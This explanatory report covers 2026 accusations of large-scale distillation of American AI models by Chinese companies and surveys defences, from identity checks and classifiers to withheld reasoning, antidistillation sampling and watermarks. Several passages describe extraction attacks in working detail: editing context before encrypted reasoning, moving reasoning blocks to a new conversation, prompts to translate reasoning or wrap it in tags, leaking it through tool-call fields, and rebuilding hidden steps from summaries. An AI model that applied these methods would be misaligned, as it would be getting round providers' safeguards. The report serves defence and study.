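In 2026, two American developers and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Anthropic published accusations in February and again in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* and ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) covered the September figures. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). OpenAI disclosed another campaign on 30 September, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) reports its scale.

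| Accuser | Accused | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, September | Alibaba, one of seven labs named | Over 151 million exchanges from May to July |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 |
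| OpenAI, September | Moonshot AI, for a "core cluster" of the activity | 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July |

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, and it reported that the companies reached Claude through resellers. It traced the February campaigns, which totalled over 16 million exchanges, to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek prompted Claude to grade answers and to write out the reasoning behind finished ones. In some prompts, it requested replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Moonshot AI and MiniMax mainly sought skills for AI agents, such as coding and using software tools. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

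The campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba was about nine times as large as the three February campaigns combined. It peaked at nearly three million exchanges a day, three times the traffic of the hypothetical bank. According to ClawBeat, copiers also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude to use as training data.

The campaign against OpenAI was much smaller but targeted the models' hidden reasoning. The operators exploited a flaw in how the service handled encrypted reasoning traces to make the models reproduce them as readable text. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. Google had also reported an attempt to copy its Gemini model with over 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* (2026).

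The published evidence for these accusations varies. Anthropic based its February attributions on technical data about the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot AI staff. It also compared MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. Outsiders cannot check the underlying records. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking Moonshot AI to the campaign and told CyberScoop that it was withholding further details for security reasons. It was also unsure whether all the activity came from the same campaign.

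The joint advisory's timeline conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in early 2025, before GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek could have used those two models only for later versions of its own, which the advisory does not mention at that point.

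### How much the copying helped

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. The scale shows that the companies valued the data, but not how much the data improved their models.

Lambert doubts that distillation was a crucial factor. He considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter much. For Moonshot AI and MiniMax, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, for a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens. This is enough to improve a model noticeably, since Olmo 3, a model he worked on, used a fine-tuning dataset of about 20 billion tokens. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed length, and would fall to about 16 billion at 1,000 tokens per exchange.

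CNAS uses Lambert's figures to argue the opposite. It concludes that even a share of the extracted tokens would far exceed the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1, which the research group Epoch AI put at 6.4 billion tokens. But by Lambert's method, DeepSeek's own 150,000 exchanges come to between 1.5 and 3.8 billion tokens, less than the R1 dataset. CNAS's argument is stronger for Alibaba, whose 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert was writing in February, before Anthropic disclosed the Alibaba campaign.

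Volume is also a crude measure because teacher data sometimes makes a student worse. The best models also now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Most of the computing power goes into producing these attempts, and Lambert notes that they must come from the student itself. A teacher can still help by grading them, which CNAS considers especially valuable when success is hard to judge, as in converting a large program to another language.

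The best argument that distillation has a large effect is that competitive companies would be unlikely to put so much effort into it if it weren't worthwhile. CNAS adds that a researcher at Fudan University has urged Chinese companies to stop relying on "shortcuts", and that Epoch AI found gains from distillation on specific benchmarks. But CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the overall gain. A proper test would train the same model with and without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders don't have. Chinese models do relatively well at coding and worse at abstract puzzles, which is what one would expect if they had learned from American models, but also if the companies had put their own resources into coding.

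Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* takes a middle position, arguing that some Chinese labs have come to rely on distillation and others don't need it, so losing access would be a temporary setback that hurt the smaller independent labs most. On the available evidence, this is more plausible than the agencies' claim about all six companies. But it should not reassure the bank, and neither should Lambert's doubts, which concern general-purpose models. He accepts that distillation can bring large gains in a particular skill, and a rival lender wants only a narrow skill.

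### Replies and counter-accusations

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American allegations on 9 September. It said they had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its models. A memo from Fudan University interprets the American campaign as an effort to align access to advanced AI, and the competition around it, with American interests. CyberScoop asked Moonshot AI for comment on OpenAI's accusation, but its article includes no reply.

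The ministry's point about the technique is correct, and Anthropic and the US agencies accept it. But it doesn't address the more specific charge that the companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service. That dispute is about the facts, and the accusers still hold the strongest evidence.

Critics also object that the accusers built their own models from other people's work. The Decoder mocked Google and OpenAI for complaining about data theft. Ahmed and colleagues got commercial models to reproduce long passages of famous novels, so those models were trained on text their developers did not write.

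AI companies also learn from one another's models. Lambert's *The distillation panic* (Interconnects, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer for OpenAI asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert adds that Nvidia's Nemotron models draw heavily on Chinese ones, and that his own institute has used both open and closed models as teachers. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) reports signs of heavy distillation in most well-known models, with Claude among the exceptions. The signs were contradictory statements by a model about its own identity and similar responses across models. Such similarities could also arise without deliberate copying, because public web pages contain a lot of chatbot-written text.

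These cases differ. Nvidia learned from models whose developers had published the weights. xAI's case is the closest parallel to the Chinese campaigns, since OpenAI's terms generally forbid using its models to build competing ones. According to Lambert, providers have rarely enforced such terms, and many smaller developers have probably broken them. He therefore objects to the phrase "distillation attack". He would call the use of false identities and the extraction of hidden reasoning "jailbreaking" or "abuse", so that policies against them do not also restrict distillation, which academics and small companies depend on.

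## Limiting access, hiding reasoning and detecting extraction

A provider's terms of service can forbid copying, but some people ignore them. The provider can counter these people at several points as a request passes through the interface.

| Control, in the order a request meets it | What it denies a copier |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and regional limits | Cheap, anonymous accounts |
| Rate limits | Many answers in a short time |
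| Input classifiers | Replies to prompts that ask for hidden reasoning |
| Removing or rounding scores | Extra information in each answer |
| Summarised or withheld reasoning | The steps that led to each answer |
| Output classifiers | Reasoning that leaks despite the earlier controls |
| Account bans | Further use of an account after detection |

### Identity checks and regional limits

A provider can ask for proof of identity before opening an account and refuse requests from regions where it does not sell its service. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

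OpenAI changed its rules for intermediaries on 20 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Companies that resell direct access to OpenAI's models now need prior approval, but those that only build the models into their own apps do not. The new rules also forbid extracting hidden reasoning on someone else's behalf, even if the person extracting it never trains a model.

Copiers can get around identity checks by going through resellers. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of "transfer stations", proxies that pass on requests from blocked regions, so the provider sees the proxy's account instead of the copier's. Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

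The bank is in a better position because it already checks its customers' identities, so a rival would struggle to create thousands of fake customers. But the rival could pay real customers to ask questions on its behalf.

### Rate limits

The Frontier Model Forum points out that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier can obtain. If the bank allows each account 50 questions a day, a rival that wants 200,000 answers would need almost eleven years with one account, but only 20 days with 200. With 20,000 accounts, it could finish in a day by asking ten questions from each.

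Copiers do spread their requests in this way. At the peak of the July campaign against OpenAI, users sent only about four prompts each over two days. Any limit low enough to stop that would make the service useless to ordinary customers. Rate limits also don't protect the bank's simple loan model, which an attacker can reconstruct from three answers.

Looking at patterns of use is therefore more useful. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and volumes typical of a large company. A provider can also lower the limit for suspicious accounts. Anthropic does this to accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning, according to a Chinese news report by 许, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

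### Input classifiers

An input classifier is a program, often a small model, that decides whether a request looks suspicious. 许 reports that Anthropic's classifier has caught prompts asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it between particular tags. OpenAI also trains the main model to refuse such prompts, using past successful attacks as examples. The model must still answer a customer who asks "why am I too late to dispute this?", because she wants an explanation rather than a copy of the reasoning trace.

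Anthropic screens traffic in two stages because running a powerful classifier on every request would take a lot of compute. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this approach in an earlier system that detects jailbreaks. A probe that needs little compute checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Only suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier, which examines both the request and the response. If the bank's probe flagged 1% of requests, the stronger classifier would check 10,000 a day instead of a million.

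These classifiers work best against prompts that ask for something unusual. They work less well against a rival that only wants answers about overdrafts, because it can ask the same questions a customer would.

### Removing or rounding scores

Rounding the loan model's probabilities makes copying slower but does not prevent it. If the bank rounds them to one decimal place, a new customer with no missed payments gets 0.3 instead of 0.2689, so the attacker's equation gives the wrong result.

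The attacker can recover the lost precision by finding the points where the rounded score changes. It changes from 0.4 to 0.5 at a true probability of 0.45 (log-odds of −0.20) and from 0.5 to 0.6 at a true probability of 0.55 (log-odds of 0.20). By varying the applicant's time with the bank, the attacker finds that these changes happen at 0.80 and 1.20 years. The log-odds rise by 0.40 over 0.40 years, so the attacker correctly concludes that the parameter w₁ is 1. Each query can halve the remaining range, so about ten queries locate each point to within a thousandth of a year.

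Withholding a language model's log-probabilities doesn't prevent distillation, because a copier can still train on the text. Hiding or rounding scores also takes useful information from honest users. A developer may want to use the scores to send low-scoring answers to a member of staff, and a loan officer who sees scores rounded to one decimal place can't tell an applicant at 0.56 from one at 0.64.

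### Summarised and withheld reasoning

OpenAI shows users a summary of the model's reasoning, but the model still needs the full trace later in the conversation to continue from its earlier work. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how this works with Claude. The interface returns the reasoning as an encrypted block that the developer can't read, and the developer's software sends the block back with the next message so that the model can read it.

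Copiers could exploit this. A user could edit the part of the conversation that precedes an encrypted block to get Claude to decrypt the reasoning and print it. In the campaign against OpenAI, the operators moved encrypted reasoning into a different conversation and had a model write it out there.

OpenAI and Anthropic now tie reasoning to the conversation that produced it. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards the reasoning that follows an edited message. It also prevents older models with weaker protection from reading a newer model's reasoning. Anthropic's interface returns an error if the standing instructions, tools or messages before a reasoning block have changed. On several models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. This makes it harder for copiers to move their collected transcripts to new accounts after a ban.

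Anthropic's check on edited conversations applies to every account on its newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 models, it covers only accounts opened since 31 August 2026. Anthropic started with new accounts because most of the abuse came from them, but attackers could still use older accounts to avoid the check on those models.

#### How much a summary gives away

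In OpenAI's comparison of full traces with summaries, two copies of the same student model learned from the work of one of its strongest models, and both then had a short period of reinforcement learning. 日本時事新聞 gives their scores on two security tests. These are the results when the students could use the most computation on each task, about 520,000 tokens by OpenAI's weighted count:

| Test | Stage | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
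|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full traces clearly helped, but the student trained on summaries also learned a lot. After reinforcement learning, it scored higher than the student trained on full traces had scored before reinforcement learning. With a much smaller allowance of about 16,000 tokens, the student trained on summaries scored higher on ExploitBench, at 18.0% compared with 13.6% for the other student. OpenAI plans to repeat the experiment with other students and training methods.

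Anthropic has reported a similar gap. According to 许, a student model trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries.

A copier can narrow this gap. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) gave a weak open model the summaries and final answers, asked it to write out the missing steps, and trained a student on these reconstructions. The method looked ineffective at first, but after reinforcement learning the student had improved about as much as one trained on the original traces. They also used this method to copy reasoning skills from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6.

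The reconstructed steps don't have to match the hidden ones. In related experiments, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation increases the number of problems a student model can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then helps it solve them more often. The teacher's data therefore only has to give the student a useful start.

OpenAI's results make summaries look like a better defence, but the two studies tested different things. OpenAI's student model apparently learned from the summaries without anyone expanding them first. Javaheri and colleagues used small models and mathematics problems, which may be easier to reconstruct than long security tasks. Neither study shows what a large company could achieve with its full computing budget. The evidence so far suggests that hiding traces makes copying more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

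For the bank, a summary may protect private rules better than it protects general skills. A weak model can fill in the days between March and May, but if neither the summary nor the answer contains the bank's internal rule for waiving a fee, the rival would have to work out that rule from many answers.

### Output classifiers

An output classifier checks the response before it reaches the user. OpenAI's looks for leaked reasoning in the answer and in tool calls, which are instructions a model sends to other software. If a developer gives the model a tool for looking up exchange rates and adds a "notes" field, the model could write its whole reasoning into that field. The developer's software would then receive the reasoning even if the visible answer contained only the rate. O'Shei explains that OpenAI therefore scans the contents of a tool call before returning them.

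The final answer is harder to protect because the customer needs it. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof. Removing steps would hinder copiers but also make the proof less useful to an honest researcher.

### Account bans

OpenAI looks for links between accounts and bans whole groups. According to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026), it acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, and the pace increased significantly over the summer. 许 reports that Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack.

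The speed of a ban matters because copiers can open new accounts. If a copier sent the bank 50 questions an hour from each account and every account lasted two hours before being banned, it would need 2,000 accounts to collect 200,000 answers. If accounts lasted a week, it would need about 24. The NSA, CISA and FBI add that some copiers' systems switch to another route automatically when a provider blocks one.

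### What OpenAI and Anthropic achieved

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) reports average success rates from a test of the company's combined defences. Six AI models acted as attackers, with only the information available to an outside user, and adapted their approach to the target's replies.

| Target of the attack | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
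|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| Reasoning from the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

This is a very large improvement, but the model and the safeguards both changed, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. An average can also hide one method that works reliably, and a copier who found that method would use only that. OpenAI has begun to apply some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra too.

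Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) measures actual copying rather than test attacks. It estimates from "early evidence" that the company's new methods cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this reduction was measured in reasoning tokens extracted.

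Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a well-disguised campaign would make the reduction look larger than it was. Even a 99% reduction could leave someone copying the model with a useful amount of data. By Lambert's method, 1% of the output from the campaign attributed to Alibaba would be 15 to 38 billion tokens, comparable in size to the fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 3. This estimate probably overstates what would remain, since not all of those tokens would have been reasoning.

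Anthropic's classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. Since 24 September, Anthropic has again charged for requests blocked by any safeguard with a false-positive rate below this level, which makes repeated attempts more expensive for copiers. Anthropic also gave up what it called meaningful revenue, because the copiers had been paying for trillions of tokens. 许 reports that Anthropic acknowledged that this revenue gives providers a financial reason to do nothing, and warned that copiers will move to less protected models if other companies don't act.

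### Detecting copying from traffic

Someone trying to copy a model who asks ordinary questions and wants only the answers can pass every check on individual requests. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights with "complete and transparent reasoning". An honest customer could easily send this prompt, and it becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

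Traffic detectors therefore examine many requests together. PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues introduced in 2019, measures the distance between each new query from a user and the most similar earlier ones. For ordinary users, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. When an attacker generates queries by slightly changing old ones, the distances no longer fit that curve. SEAT, from 2021, counts pairs of very similar queries and flags an account that has too many.

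Both methods were designed mainly for image classifiers, and they work less well when someone copying a model draws varied questions from natural text. For example, a rival could collect real questions about loans from public forums and never send two that are alike.

Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, instead test whether a group of queries as a whole differs from normal traffic. Their method works as follows:

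1. A language model turns each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings have similar numbers.
2. The software collects a window of 1,500 incoming queries and compares it with samples of the same size from past honest traffic.
3. For each comparison, it calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The squared MMD is the average similarity within the incoming window, plus the average similarity within the honest sample, minus twice the average similarity between the two.
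4. It averages the result over 20 honest samples and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold.

Suppose the average similarity within the bank's normal traffic is 0.3. If the incoming queries are also normal, all three averages are about 0.3 and the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. If a copier concentrates on mortgage questions, the average similarity among queries in the window might rise to 0.5, and their average similarity to normal traffic might fall to 0.2. The result is 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.4.

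The software sets the threshold by comparing pairs of honest samples and taking a value that 95% of the results stay below, so the bank doesn't need examples of attacks.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 14 combinations of attack queries and normal queries, and adapted PRADA and SEAT to the same conditions. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm.

| Share of attack queries in the window | MMD | SEAT | PRADA |
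|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 0.3% | 13.6% | 7.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% | 31.7% | 18.9% |
| 10% | 93.7% | 64.5% | 25.4% |
| 25% | 100% | 93.2% | 58.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 77.8% |

The new method did much better than PRADA and SEAT, although they were at a disadvantage outside their original setting. Attack queries based on Wikipedia text were the hardest to detect in small numbers, because they were close in meaning to the normal queries. Harmless changes in real traffic could also set off the alarm. If the bank announced a new overdraft fee, for example, thousands of customers might ask about it on the same day.

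### Why many alarms are false

Suppose 0.1% of the bank's one million daily requests come from attackers trying to copy its model, and a classifier flags 90% of these requests and 0.1% of honest ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious requests and 999 of the 999,000 honest ones, so more than half of the flags are wrong.

| Malicious share of requests | False-alarm rate | Correct flags a day | False flags a day | Flags that are correct |
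|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | About 1,000 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 900 | About 100 | 90% |

The share of blocked requests that are honest therefore depends on how common copying is, as well as on the false-positive rate, so a rate below 0.1%, such as Anthropic's, doesn't mean that fewer than 0.1% of blocked requests are honest. In the first example, if the bank charged for blocked requests, honest customers would pay about half of the charges.

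The bank could wait for a second flag before it acts against an account. If false flags were independent, an honest customer who sent ten requests would have about a 1% chance of at least one flag, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of at least two. In practice they are not independent, because a customer who always asks the assistant to explain every step may trigger the same classifier repeatedly.

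Testing windows of traffic would produce fewer false alarms. The bank's daily traffic fills about 667 windows of 1,500 requests, so a false-alarm rate of 0.3% means about two false alarms a day. But if the copiers' requests were spread evenly through the traffic, an average window would contain only one or two of them, far below the 75 malicious requests in the hardest case Liu and colleagues tested. So the bank would first have to group requests by account, or by accounts that seem to belong together.

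### Linking accounts and sharing evidence

Details outside the text of a request can reveal such groups. Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts by their identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

This kind of evidence also makes a flag more reliable. In the first example above, the odds that a flagged request is malicious are 900 to 999, or about 0.9 to 1. Suppose the account also shares a payment card with 30 others, and such sharing is 50 times as common among copiers as among honest customers. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to about 45 to 1, a probability of 98%.

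A copier can avoid this by dividing its requests among several companies, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. The NSA, CISA and FBI therefore recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare suspicious activity. OpenAI and Anthropic already share technical signs of attacks with other AI companies, and other companies had also seen some of the copiers that Anthropic identified. The agencies also recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers, which is riskier when many suspects are honest users.

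OpenAI advises other developers to keep a record of successful attacks and retry them after every update. The bank could do this with little effort, and it would show whether a change to the assistant had reopened an old vulnerability.

### What honest users give up

Hidden reasoning makes it harder to find out why a system failed. O'Shei argues that reasoning traces, though not always reliable, often give the first sign that an AI agent is going wrong, and that seeing them may let someone stop it before it does damage. Users also pay for reasoning tokens they can't read. The objection to hiding reasoning is strongest for companies that rent a model from another provider. The bank runs its own model, so its staff can see the full traces even if customers can't.

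Tying reasoning to an unchanged conversation also creates work for developers. Their software often replaces old messages with a summary to shorten a long conversation, trims tool output, or changes instructions partway through. With OpenAI's new models, such edits now remove the later reasoning. The model may have to repeat that reasoning, which takes more time and money and can make the answers worse. With Claude, the request fails unless the developer has agreed to drop the affected reasoning.

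Both companies offer their own tools for shortening conversations without this problem. Anthropic adds that leaving earlier messages unchanged can reduce costs, because the system can reuse work it has already done. But developers who adopt these tools become more dependent on one provider.

Stricter identity checks also burden students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers have imitated their accounts. Regional limits block honest users as well as copiers. A wrongful block could leave a bank customer without help just before a payment deadline, so the bank should give her a quick way to reach a person. OpenAI has not published how often its new defences block legitimate requests, as 日本時事新聞 notes, so outsiders can't judge how much inconvenience came with the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%.

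## Altering and marking outputs to spoil or trace copies

Some copiers will get past every check. A provider can still alter its answers to make them less useful for training, which is called output perturbation, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. Because honest customers may also receive altered answers, the changes must harm a copy much more than they harm those customers.

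### Choosing tokens that harm a copy

A language model often has several acceptable next tokens. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, describe a way to favour the ones that would teach a copy badly. The provider doesn't know which student model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called a proxy student, as a stand-in. The method works as follows:

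1. The provider calculates which small change to the proxy's weights would most increase its loss on a chosen task, such as mathematics.
2. It saves a second version of the proxy, with the weights moved a tiny distance h in that direction. This version is slightly worse at the task.
3. For each new token, both proxies calculate log-probabilities for all the candidates. The harm score of a candidate t is Δ(t) = (log-probability in the worse proxy − log-probability in the original proxy) / h.
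4. The software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(log p(t)/τ + λΔ(t)). Here p(t) is the main model's own probability, τ (the temperature) sets how random the choice is, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

If a token becomes more likely as the proxy gets worse, training on that token makes the proxy worse, at least for small changes. This is why the two proxies can estimate the harm without any training.

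Suppose the bank's model gives "so" a probability of 60% and a harm score of −1, and "but" a probability of 40% and a harm score of 1, with τ = 1. These probabilities stay the same when λ = 0, but raising λ to 0.5 lowers "so" to 36% and raises "but" to 64%.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on a reasoning model with seven billion parameters, and it worked even though the student came from a different model family than the proxy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20%. Antidistillation sampling pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation while leaving the teacher's accuracy at 70%. Simply making the teacher's choices more random cut the teacher's accuracy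 to 20% for the same effect.

Even so, few banks would accept an assistant that loses a fifth of its accuracy. Savani and colleagues published sample answers that show what customers would see. At a setting where the teacher scored 82%, its reasoning about the price of a wallet reads almost normally, apart from an arithmetic error and a stray mention of "Stingy Betty". At 71%, its response to a problem about selling paintings begins with unrelated words and a statement that the model isn't designed for sales calculations, then gives the correct answer. At 28%, much of the reasoning is gibberish in English and Chinese.

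### Changing the model or its reasoning

*DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) builds the defence into the model itself. It retrains only the last layer, to keep the answers correct while making the reasoning, but not the final answer, as different as possible from what several proxy students would predict. It needs no extra computation for each token, whereas antidistillation sampling runs two proxies every time. But the provider can't adjust the strength of the defence without retraining the layer.

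In trace rewriting, a second language model rewrites each reasoning trace before the user sees it. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, automated the search for the most damaging instructions. A language model proposed instructions, the researchers measured how much each one harmed proxy student models, and the language model used these scores to propose better ones. With the best instruction, students scored below 20% on two mathematics benchmarks, a loss of up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on one benchmark and 22% on the other.

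The teacher improved because the rewriting model corrected its mistakes. That model had about 120 billion parameters, while the teacher had only seven billion. A company protecting its best model has no better model to do the rewriting, so it shouldn't expect the same benefit.

It is also unclear how well these methods work against strong students, which a well-funded copier would probably use. Ma and colleagues found that stronger students lost more accuracy. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), whose method switches the teacher's reasoning between styles such as "Dead-end" and "Jargon", reports the opposite, with a strong student losing only about 6 to 7%.

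All these methods mainly alter reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic already withhold, so they are most useful to a provider that wants to show full traces. If the bank's assistant only answers "yes, until Friday", there is little to alter without making the answer wrong.

### Reusing randomness across accounts

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and controls only the random numbers used to pick tokens. The software sorts each question into a group by meaning and counts how many questions the account has asked in that group. The group and the count together determine the seed, the starting value for the random numbers. All accounts therefore share one seed for their first question about overdrafts and another for their second.

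A customer with one account gets a new seed for each request, so her answers are as accurate and varied as before. But a rival who asks the same question once from each of 200 new accounts gets the same answer every time.

The theory bounds the gap between a student's error on its training examples and its error on new ones. If a copier has K accounts and sends T queries from each, the usual bound shrinks as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, where every query is the same, it shrinks only as 1/√T, so with 200 accounts the bound is about 14 times as large. When queries differ, the corresponding part of the bound shrinks as 1/√(NT), where N is the number of groups the queries fall into, so the defence is weaker against a copier who asks about many subjects.

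Diao and colleagues tested this on mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval):

| Test | Student | Before distillation | After ordinary distillation | After distillation with shared seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
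| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students still kept between 56% and 81% of their usual gain. The test also favoured the defence, because the copier asked every question in ten wordings, which concentrated the queries in fewer groups. Organisations with a good reason to use many accounts, such as academic evaluators, would get less varied answers, so Diao and colleagues recommend giving them separate access.

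### Adding noise to scores

If an interface returns scores, the provider can alter those instead of the text. *Caliber* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds Gaussian noise to the model's raw scores before they are converted to probabilities, but only for accounts that a detector has flagged. Noise that barely affects one model can ruin another's outputs, so *Caliber* scales the noise to the typical gap between the model's two highest scores.

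Suppose the bank has a model that sorts messages into complaints and fraud reports, and the gap between the two categories' scores is typically 2. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score leaves the category of a typical message unchanged 92% of the time, compared with 76% for a standard deviation of 2. The bank can use a fitted curve to work out how much noise would produce any chosen accuracy. When Wang and colleagues fitted the curve to each model, the average error in hitting the target was 0.6 to 1.4% across more than 30 combinations of model and dataset.

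Recovering the original scores on one input provably requires a minimum number of repeated queries. A student model learns from many different inputs, so this minimum does not limit copying.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark doesn't prevent copying, but it may help a provider prove that copying took place. A common kind, the green-list watermark, works like this:

1. A secret key and the last few tokens determine which part of the vocabulary, such as half, is "green". The list changes as the text continues.
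2. The software slightly raises the scores of green tokens, so they appear more often than chance would predict.
3. A student trained on this text may learn a weaker version of the same preference.
4. To test a suspect model, the provider gives it n different texts to continue and measures the average probability, g, that the next token is green.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's outputs are independent of the key. If that is true and half of the vocabulary is green, g should be close to 0.5. The probability of a result at least as high as g is then at most e^(−2n(g − 0.5)²), so this bound is a conservative p-value. With 1,000 texts, a g of 0.52 gives a p-value of 0.45, which is no evidence of copying, while 0.55 gives 0.007. With 10,000 texts, even 0.52 gives 0.0003.

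In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) make the mark easier for a student model to learn. They use a proxy student to find green tokens that a student would already be likely to produce, and boost those the most. On GSM8K, this lowered the p-value from 0.09 to 0.01 at the same teacher accuracy. But a p-value of 0.01 is weak grounds for an accusation, since a provider that tested 100 innocent models might get such a result by chance.

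Ma and colleagues use a different kind of mark. They hide an association between a secret trigger and a target phrase in 10% of the reasoning traces, then check whether a suspect model responds to the trigger. They compared this with four other watermarks, using 20 test questions on a Llama-3.1-8B student:

| Watermark | Marked copies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing words with synonyms | 100% | 100% |
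| Hidden wave pattern in the probabilities (GINSEW) | 6% | 16% |
| Green list | 0% | 0% |
| Messages inserted directly into the text | 100% | 2% |
| Trigger added by rewriting | 100% | 2% |

The first row shows why a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

Some fingerprint tests need no change to the outputs. The tester gives the original model and the suspected copy the same inputs and measures how often their outputs match. Outputs can also match because both models are right or because their developers used similar training data, so the test needs a comparison with unrelated models.

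### Testing ten defences under the same conditions

Most of these methods looked promising in their designers' own experiments, which used different models, questions and attacks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, published a common benchmark in October 2026. It covers ten defences:

| Purpose | Defences |
|---|---|
| Detect suspicious queries | MMD, PRADA, SEAT |
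| Make answers less useful for training | Antidistillation sampling, DOGe, trace rewriting |
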